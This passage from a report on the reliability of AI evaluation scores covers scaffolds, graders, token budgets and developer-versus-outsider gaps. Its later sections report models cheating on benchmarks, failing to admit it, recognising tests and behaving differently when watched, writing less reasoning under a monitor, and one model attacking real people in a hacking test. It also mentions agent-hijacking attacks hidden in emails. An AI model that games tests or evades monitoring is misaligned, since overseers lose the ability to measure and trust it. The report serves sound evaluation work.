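Here *M* is the variance of the lasting differences between models, *S* is the variance of advantages that a model has only in certain scaffolds, and *k* is the number of scaffolds. If *M* and *S* are equal, a tester can reach at most 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four.

Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks to Online Mind2Web would have raised its figure by less than 0.01. The estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

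Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had a reliability of at least 0.93 on every benchmark. A regulator who approves a finished product can therefore rely on such a ranking, but it would be useless for comparing downloadable models, because a criminal could put them in any scaffold. The scores were less reliable than the rankings, which is a problem for rules that set a fixed score threshold.

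Scaffolds affect safety evaluations too, though often by less. Gringras tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, with more than 60,000 graded responses. On average across the models and benchmarks, ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed measured safety by less than 2 points, while a third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model, and this often dropped the multiple-choice options.

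The averages hid opposite effects on individual models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 look 16.8 points less safe and Meta's Llama 4 look 18.8 points safer. If the two models had started with equal scores, these shifts would have left them 35.6 points apart.

### Graders

A grading program gives the same answer the same grade every time, but the grade may be wrong. SWE-bench grades a code repair by running software tests on it. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post about a Claude model, quotes an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-Bench Verified problems. More than a third had tests that rejected correct solutions for not matching details missing from the problem description. One test required a function with a particular name, which a model could only guess or remember.

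The prompt can prevent some of these errors. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its prompt tells models not to modify the tests. Otherwise, a model might sensibly rename part of the program and update the tests to match, then fail because the grader uses the original tests.

Software tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review AI-written repairs for 95 SWE-Bench Verified issues. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the repairs that passed the tests. A score based on tests therefore measures something easier than writing repairs that a professional would accept.

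LLM judges are usually reliable when they only have to compare an answer with a known correct one. Hua and colleagues graded seven models' ARC-Challenge answers with an OpenAI judge and a Google judge, and each model's average score differed by less than 1 point between the two judges.

Judging quality is harder, and people disagree about it too. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which people choosing the better of two chatbot replies agreed with each other about 81% of the time when ties were left out, and 63% when ties counted. In the same study, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time. On such questions, a strong LLM judge predicted one person's choice roughly as well as another person would.

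A detailed marking scheme can bring AI judges' grades closer to those of experts. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well agents investigate and repair hacked computers. A security expert graded a sample of the agents' work without seeing the judges' grades, and the expert's and judges' grades were within one point of each other on 98% of the checkpoints. Of the three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, OpenAI's was the strictest, but switching judges did not change the ranking of the models. Disagreements were much larger in the institutes' joint tests. They arose over whether an agent's behaviour was acceptable, and the human graders often disagreed about that too.

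*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research showing that LLM judges recognise and favour their own writing, which could help one developer's models. *SecRespond* found little sign of this bias. A judge can also be consistently wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites another study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with people's grades.

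Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for its test of office work. It assigns each check on the marking scheme to one judge, which grades that check for every model. A strict judge therefore lowers every model's score on that check, though it could still favour its own company's model.

Crude graders are a particular problem in safety evaluations. Some testers identify refusals by keyword search, which might count "I can't stress this enough: wear gloves when you mix these" as a refusal because it contains "I can't". Gringras regraded responses with a keyword program instead of the LLM judge, and the new grades would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) cites work by Beyer and colleagues showing that the choice of grader alone can make safety results from different papers incomparable.

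### Averages, best attempts and majority votes

When a model attempts each task several times, the tester has to combine the results into one score. Suppose two models, V and W, attempt each of 100 tasks ten times.

| Successes in ten attempts | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 tasks | 20 tasks |
| 7 | 15 tasks | 20 tasks |
| 3 | 5 tasks | 40 tasks |
| 0 | 40 tasks | 20 tasks |

V succeeds in 520 of its 1,000 attempts (400 + 105 + 15) and W in 460 (200 + 140 + 120). A tester could report any of these scores:

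| Rule | Model V | Model W |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 52% | 46% |
| Best of ten: at least one success | 60% | 80% |
| Majority: more than five successes | 55% | 40% |

The same answers from W could score 40%, 46% or 80%, depending on the scoring rule. Which model scores higher also depends on the rule, because W can do more of the tasks than V but is less dependable. If the threshold were 50%, only V would reach it under the average and majority rules, but both models would under the best-of-ten rule.

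On questions with short answers, the tester may instead use majority voting, submitting whichever answer the model gave most often. If W's wrong answers are all different, a correct answer that appears three times in ten wins the vote, and W scores 80% by this method as well. But if W keeps making the same mistake, the wrong answer wins.

This choice also affects how impressive a real result seems. UK AISI gave several models ten attempts each at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete it. As *How good is Mythos?* points out, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times and GPT-5.5 twice, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two completed almost the same number of steps on average. All of these statements are correct, but a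 government would be far more alarmed to hear that a model was the first to break into the network than that it completed slightly more steps than the last one.

The rule for scoring repeated attempts can change which scaffold looks best. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran four models in four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, with four attempts at each task. For a Qwen model, Codex was the best scaffold when only the best of the four attempts counted, but it tied with Pi when the attempts were averaged.

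Evaluators also choose how to score a single attempt at a task with several requirements. On one test of reading long documents, Artificial Analysis counts an answer only if it meets every criterion. On another test, which involves office software, it gives partial credit for the goals an agent achieves but no credit if the agent breaks a safety rule. A model that met nine of ten criteria on every document would score 90% with partial credit and zero if it had to meet all ten.

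## How the effort spent on a model changes its score

Two testers who use the same benchmark and grader can get different scores because one of them works harder. One may run the test overnight on default settings, while the other may spend weeks reading failed attempts, rewriting prompts and rerunning the test with a bigger budget.

This elicitation effort includes the time staff spend, the number of prompts they try and the computing power they use for each task. A tester can also allow the model more attempts, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of similar tasks. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance by the same amount as training with five to twenty times more computing power would have. A regulator who doesn't know how much effort went into two scores could therefore conclude that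 one model is better when its tester only worked harder.

### Scores as lower bounds

A model that solves a task without cheating is able to do it, but a failure is harder to interpret. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) called some failures "spurious" because they are easy to fix and aren't evidence about the model's ability, as when an agent can't open a file because the instructions give the wrong folder. Other failures look like real limits, with no obvious fix. A third kind is easy to fix for one test, but the fix might make the model worse at other tasks.

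METR told testers to fix every spurious failure, if necessary by counting the run as a success. Deciding which failures are spurious takes judgement, so two careful testers could score the same failed run differently.

A capability score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, apart from chance error. More effort might produce a higher score.

In tests of safeguards, more effort by the testers makes the model look worse. A jailbreak-resistance score shows only that a model withstood the attacks somebody tried. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes tests of a downloadable Chinese model for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. The US centre tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It also used an automated system that keeps developing new attacks against a particular model.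 GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than other downloadable models, but fewer than closed American models.

Suppose each new attack has a 2% chance of working on a model. A tester who tries ten attacks has an 18% chance of finding one that works, and a tester who tries 100 has an 87% chance. The first tester will probably report that the model is robust, while the second will probably report that the same model is vulnerable. For downloadable models, even a thorough search for prompts isn't enough, because users can alter the model itself to remove its refusals. CAISI therefore describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

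Developers have reason to vary the effort they put into testing. A high capability score helps to sell a model but could also trigger legal duties, and a thorough search for jailbreaks makes the safeguards look weak. A regulator who relies on developers' scores therefore needs a way to check how hard they tried. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice commit to eliciting their models' capabilities well.

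### What larger budgets did to scores

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published results from hacking tests with unusually large token budgets. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

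Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. UK AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each would add about 5.4 points. At that rate, if a law set its threshold at 25%, the model would be below it at 20 million tokens and above it at 30 million.

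An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which a government can easily afford. But if every doubling of tokens adds the same number of points to the score, each further gain costs twice as much as the last.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because UK AISI puts the longest task in its suite at 12 hours. The larger budget also made the trend across the past year's models about 60% steeper. Two governments could therefore test the same models with different budgets and disagree about how fast hacking ability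 is growing.

Small budgets particularly affect long tasks. In hacking and software work, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

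UK AISI nevertheless kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress, so that results would stay comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate their time horizons. A small token budget can keep an ageing test useful for ranking models, but the scores then understate what the models can do.

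On tasks other than hacking, the effect of a larger budget depends on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five other benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind the follow-up.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, at most (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
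| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains were small on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro partly because testers already use large token budgets there. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

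Some of the improvement came from letting models resubmit answers. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when the software told it whether each answer was right. A hacker gets this kind of feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked. Someone who asks an expert-level question usually can't tell which answer is correct, so the higher score would exaggerate how useful the model is to them.

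### Tuning without overfitting

A tester who tries many prompts and reports the best result risks overfitting, or adjusting the protocol to chance features of particular items. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 items, whatever the prompt. If a tester tries 20 prompts, the best score will typically be about 63%, which is 13 points too high through luck alone. With five prompts, the best score will typically be about 58%. The reported score therefore depends on how many prompts the tester tries, even though no prompt is better than another.

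To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three sets with no overlap. The tester starts with an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items and reads the model's answers to see how it handles them. The tester then compares prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% are for the final test. The tester shouldn't look at them while tuning, and should report only the results on this set. In the example, the prompt that scored 63% would probably score about 50% on new items.

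Saving only some of the items for the final test makes the score less precise. If a benchmark has 100 items and the tester saves 25 for the final test, a score around 50% has a standard error of 10 points instead of 5. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with thousands of items can save a larger share for the end. Testers also can't use the split to find out whether a prompt works only because all the benchmark's items share a format that real tasks lack.

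The same method works for testing safeguards. In its hijacking tests, the US centre used one set of scenarios to find the most effective public attack against each model, then measured that attack's success rate on another set.

UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for the whole process. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They have to keep test data from leaking into the tuning, fix glaring failures and try prompting techniques that might help. They also report what didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat it. A checklist makes experiments easier to compare, but UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and two teams that follow the same list may still differ in skill.

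### The same settings or the best settings

If every model is tested with identical settings, other testers can repeat the procedure, but any particular prompt or scaffold may suit one model better than another. Tuning the settings for each model avoids this problem and brings each score closer to the model's true ability. However, the score then also depends on the tester's skill, the time spent tuning and how well the tester knows the model.

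The US centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much can depend on this choice. With a prompt recommended by its developer, Z.ai, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6% on the centre's three mathematics benchmarks, about level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without that prompt, its scores were 5–10% lower, which would have put it behind DeepSeek on all three. DeepSeek apparently didn't get the same prompt, because its scores match those in NIST's evaluation from May, before GLM-5.2 came out. The comparison is fair if the aim is to see each model at its best, but nobody knows whether a similar search for a better prompt would have raised DeepSeek's scores too.

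The centre does some tuning, but it gives every model the same scaffold and budget on each benchmark. Epoch AI thinks a standard scaffold is usually good enough for comparing models, but that measuring the most a model can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code. It warns that customising the scaffold for each model makes direct comparison difficult and can lead testers to keep adjusting it until the score goes up.

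The Network's guidance separates grading from generation, which covers the prompts and settings that produce the answers. Grading should always be the same, but how far to standardise generation depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should hold prompts and settings constant to learn whether a prompt works better for one model than another, but should find conditions that suit the model to learn what it is capable of.

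This is sensible advice for a single tester with a single purpose. But two institutes could both follow it and publish incomparable scores for the same benchmark, one from standard settings and the other from tuned ones. Regulators may also need both kinds of score. Tuned settings are better for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, because they show more of what a skilled user could do with it. When regulators compare developers, they need some assurance that no model had an advantage, so standard settings are better. A tester can run each model both ways and publish both scores, at roughly twice the cost.

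Evaluators could also standardise the effort instead of the settings, for example by allowing every model 20 trial prompts and one week of an engineer's time. This is fairer to unusual models than a fixed prompt, but the engineer may know one company's models well and have never used another's.

The right amount of effort also depends on which attackers the regulator is worried about. UK AISI uses elicitation experiments to imitate attackers with different skills and resources. A novice might type a simple request and give up after a few failures, while a well-funded group could build a team of AI agents and run it for weeks, so a single score can't measure the risk from both.

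### Reporting a curve instead of a single score

Plotting a model's score against its computing budget can show the effect of effort. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown proposed evaluating models with such curves because single scores hide trends in both capability and safety. McFadyen and colleagues recommend something similar, especially for tests that inform policy.

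The token budget matters most when changing it changes which model scores higher. In an invented example, model G solves 30% of tasks and model H solves 18% at a budget of 1 million tokens per task. Each doubling of the budget adds 2 points to G's score and 5 points to H's, so the two models tie at 16 million tokens and H scores higher at larger budgets.

| Budget per task | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
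| 1 million tokens | 30% | 18% |
| 4 million tokens | 34% | 28% |
| 16 million tokens | 38% | 38% |
| 64 million tokens | 42% | 48% |

G would look stronger than H to a tester with a small budget, such as 4 million tokens, but weaker to one with 64 million. If the law required safeguards for models scoring 40% or more, neither model would need them when tested with 16 million tokens, only H would at 25 million, and both would at 64 million.

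The order can also depend on whether the budget is in tokens or in money. If H costs four times as much per token, a sum that buys 64 million tokens for G buys 16 million for H, and G leads by 42% to 38%. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were almost level on UK AISI's simulated network attack at equal token budgets. *How good is Mythos?* suggests that GPT-5.5 might do substantially better for the same money, because it was four to five times cheaper per token.

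In a July 2026 note on measuring ability, METR (2026) compares several ways to summarise such a curve. A tester can report the score at a fixed budget, which is the usual practice, or the score at the point where a larger budget brings little improvement, though a curve that never levels off has no such point. A tester can also fix the score and report the budget needed to reach it, which a regulator could use to estimate how much an attacker needs to spend. In the invented case, a 40% success rate takes 32 million tokens with G and about 21 million with H. This measure can't be used for a model that doesn't reach the chosen score at any budget.

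Testers who draw curves would also have to agree on how to count tokens. UK AISI adds up everything the model reads and writes. The US centre uses a weighted count:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones, but rereads them so often that its total input reaches 10 million. The US centre would count 369,000 weighted tokens (100,000 + 69,000 + 200,000), and UK AISI would count 10.1 million. The agent would therefore stay within the US centre's limit of 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified but exceed a British limit of 10 million.

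The method of drawing the curve also affects the scores. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model one large budget and recorded when it first found a correct answer. This takes less compute than separate runs at every budget, but it can understate how well a model would do at small budgets if it had planned for them. METR points out that people also work differently when they have a day than when they have a week, and recommends telling both humans and agents their budget.

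A score that stays flat as the budget grows doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. The agent may have run into a cap on the number of turns, or its software may handle long records of earlier work badly. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and present their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its own tests by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as its budget grows.

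### When developers and outside testers disagree

The best-known disagreement concerns o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 with a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published its own result of about 10% the following April. OpenAI had reached its higher score with what its research chief, Mark Chen, called "aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in Dataconomy, 2025). OpenAI's original results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

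The two organisations may have tested slightly different things. OpenAI had tuned the released version of o3 for use in products, so that version differed from the one OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for differences from OpenAI's results, including a stronger scaffold, more computing power and a different set of problems. Without runs that change one of these factors at a time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

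Tests from 2026 show smaller gaps, mostly on software repair.

| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Outside tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | over 25% | about 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, SWE-Bench Verified | 80.6% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Verified | 80.8% | 79% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, SWE-Bench Verified | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA-Diamond | 90.1% | 90% |

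The outside scores for 2026 come from the US centre. SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek's own figures, and Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Review* (2026) gives the 80.8% for Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are practically tied at software repair by the developers' figures, but Opus leads by 5 points in the centre's test. Adding the same number of points to all the centre's scores wouldn't make them match the developers' figures, because the centre's score is more than 6 points lower for DeepSeek and only about 2 points lower for Opus. Chance could explain part of that difference, since the standard error of the centre's DeepSeek score is 2.8 points.

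The 4.3-point gap for Mythos Preview is about three times the centre's standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The centre used 489 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which can't explain the gap. Even if Mythos had solved all 11 missing problems in Anthropic's test, leaving them out would have lowered its score by only about 0.1 points. The centre thinks its scores on this benchmark are generally lower probably because of its protocol, but it hasn't published a breakdown.

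On the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek's score and the centre's are almost identical. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on this benchmark with its own runs for leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most matched closely. Developers therefore don't seem to routinely inflate scores on a simple test. On agent tests, they can honestly raise their scores in many more ways, such as by using a better scaffold or a larger budget.

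The Network advises outside testers to check that early results are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's, and to investigate large discrepancies. This can expose a faulty copy of the model or a broken setup. But if testers look for errors only when their score is lower than the developer's, they will correct mistakes that lower the model's score and miss those that raise it.

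## Leaked tests, cheating and models that recognise a test

Some errors in evaluation scores come from the model itself or from how its developer trained it. The training data may have included a test's answers, or the model may find a way to pass without doing the task. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, which can raise or lower its score.

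### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text and code, much of it from the public web. If that material includes a benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination, a model may reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out.

SWE-bench Verified is an obvious candidate for contamination because its 500 tasks are real faults in open-source software, and the human fixes have been online for years. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for Epoch AI, rate its contamination risk as high. OpenAI, which created the benchmark in 2024 by filtering an older set of tasks, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended that other developers stop too.

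OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company looked for contamination. For every task, it used GPT-5 to prompt three other models (a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so nobody can use the results to correct the models' scores.

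Memorisation helps more on this benchmark because many of its tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed, and experts found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the unstated details that many of the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one of them drew on memorised release notes for a parameter that the tests required.

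The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that could not solve any of them would score at most 84%. Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, so it must have solved at least about 50 of them. Many of the flawed tasks may have been solvable after all, or the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, and we can't tell which from the score.

Contamination distorts a ranking mainly when it helps some models more than others. Suppose models J and K can each solve 60% of unfamiliar software-repair tasks. J has seen 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks in training and solves 90% of those, while K has seen none. J then scores 66% and K scores 60%, although they are equally good at repairing software. The problem is probably worse between developers than within one company, because a company's models are likely to share much of their training data.

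Benchmark designers can put a canary string (a unique marker) in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data, but this works only if developers do so. OpenAI recommended switching from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of probing found fewer and milder cases, though many of Pro's tasks later turned out to be broken. The US centre still included Verified in its DeepSeek evaluation two months after OpenAI's recommendation, and Epoch AI still runs it but labels it "Flawed".

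### Cheating during a test

A model can also get the answers while the test is running. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and obtained its answers. Answers to public benchmarks turn up in academic papers and blog posts, so a model with a search tool may come across them by accident, even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

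NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester has set it up, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. In late 2025, the US centre, then called CAISI, used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. Staff then checked each successful case. The percentages in the table are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cheating.

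| Benchmark | What the agents did | Attempts solved by cheating | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers online | 0.3% | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the software | 0.1% | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | 0.2% | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench (known software vulnerabilities) | Satisfied the grader without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

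The SWE-bench Verified scores can be recalculated from these counts, since each model attempted 498 tasks once. Counting the cheated solutions as failures lowers o4-mini's score by 1.0 point and o3's by 0.4, and leaves the scores of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 unchanged. Those changes are smaller than the chance error of a single run. On CVE-Bench, the same correction lowers the average success rate by at least 4.8 points. That benchmark has only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them, so repairing a few tasks would remove much of the error.

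Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On Cybench, all 14 models guessed an answer at least once, and none of the guesses was right.

In July 2026, UK AISI reported much higher cheating rates for newer models, which ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. But the two institutes counted different things. The British definition, quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), covers any shortcut a model takes towards its goal that falls outside the task's scope or rules. A failed attempt can meet that definition, whereas the American percentages include only successes. The figures therefore can't be used to measure how much more common cheating has become.

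A tester who catches a model cheating still has to decide how to score the affected tasks. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating, its score is 50% if the tester counts those ten as failures and 56% if the tester excludes them from the total. A tester who misses the cheating reports 60%.

Cheating is easy to miss. If 0.2% of attempts succeed by cheating, someone who reads the records of 50 random attempts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a case of it. NIST suggests using AI tools to help review the records. Asking the model whether it cheated can't replace this review, because UK AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

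Testers can prevent some cheating by cutting off the internet. Epoch AI does this on SWE-bench Verified and also deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix. When the US centre collected its records, it allowed internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. Models therefore had more opportunity to cheat in the US centre's version of the benchmark than in Epoch AI's. Blocking the internet can break tasks, as it did in the Network's hacking tests. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, in some cases because their tests need a network connection.

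### Models that recognise a test

A safety evaluation is supposed to show how a model will behave in ordinary use, which is harder if the model can recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, covers this problem among others. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

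A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to review transcripts of its automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the 43% figure from the document Anthropic published with the model, and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

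A model can behave worse when it suspects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work.

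A small experiment on Anthropic's models, which its author calls very tentative, also suggests that a test's stated purpose matters. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The added line therefore doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 percentage points to 46. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

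Two models that would behave identically in real use can therefore get very different safety scores. Suppose both mishandle 20% of tasks normally but only 5% when they suspect a test. If one suspects a test in 90% of test runs and the other in 10%, the first will mishandle 6.5% of the test's tasks and the second 18.5%. A regulator who allowed up to 10% would approve only the first.

Test recognition could also distort comparisons between countries' models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models almost never showed awareness of being in a test until early 2026, but came close to the rate for American models within a few months. A safety comparison made before then would have compared American models that often recognised tests with Chinese models that rarely did.

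Test recognition also makes it hard to tell whether models are improving. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. Anthropic and UK AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they then examined. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

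In UK AISI's reconstructions of the incident, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested is weaker evidence, because the model might act differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

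Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's report on the UK AISI study. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning after it told them that a monitor was watching. A model may therefore show few signs of suspicion because it writes less than other models, rather than because it doesn't suspect a test.

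### Secret test items

Testers can keep items out of training data and search results by never publishing them, but then outsiders can't rerun the test to check the score or look for faults in its items. Outside researchers could audit SWE-bench Verified because anyone can read its tasks. An unpublished benchmark might contain just as many bad tasks, and only people with access could find them.

Keeping test tasks secret does less to prevent other kinds of cheating. The US centre's version of CVE-Bench is not public and includes some private tasks, yet it had the highest rate of successful cheating in the centre's study. A model may also recognise an artificial situation as a test even if it has never seen the tasks.

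Secret tests work better for comparing developers than for comparing governments' results. One institute can run the same secret items on every company's model, but another government can't check the scores unless the institute shares the items, which makes a leak more likely. If the second government writes its own secret items, its test may be easier or harder, so the two governments' scores may differ even for the same model.

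NIST began a programme of sealed tests, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST scores all the models on the same data by the same methods. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party and sets a long-term goal of hundreds of tests. It plans to publish a leaderboard that gives each score with a measure of its uncertainty.

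The first three tests all involve analysing images, and cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* describes the programme as focused on safety, but none of these tests would show whether a model can break into a network or refuses harmful requests. AITE started with results from a single model, so it could not compare models at first. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a poor result can stay away.

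NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting a model to do as well on new data and tasks as it did on those in the AITE programme, because the programme still has few of either. NIST thinks some broader conclusions may be possible "in some circumstances" once the programme has many datasets.

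## What standards and laws fix about testing

A regulator could make all testers handle sources of error in the same way, even though it can't remove every source. The Basel standards do something like this for banks, with a shared formula and rules that define most of the inputs. The standards and laws on AI testing mostly cover what testers should consider and record, and seldom specify which test items, prompt, scaffold or token budget to use.

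### NIST's draft on benchmark testing

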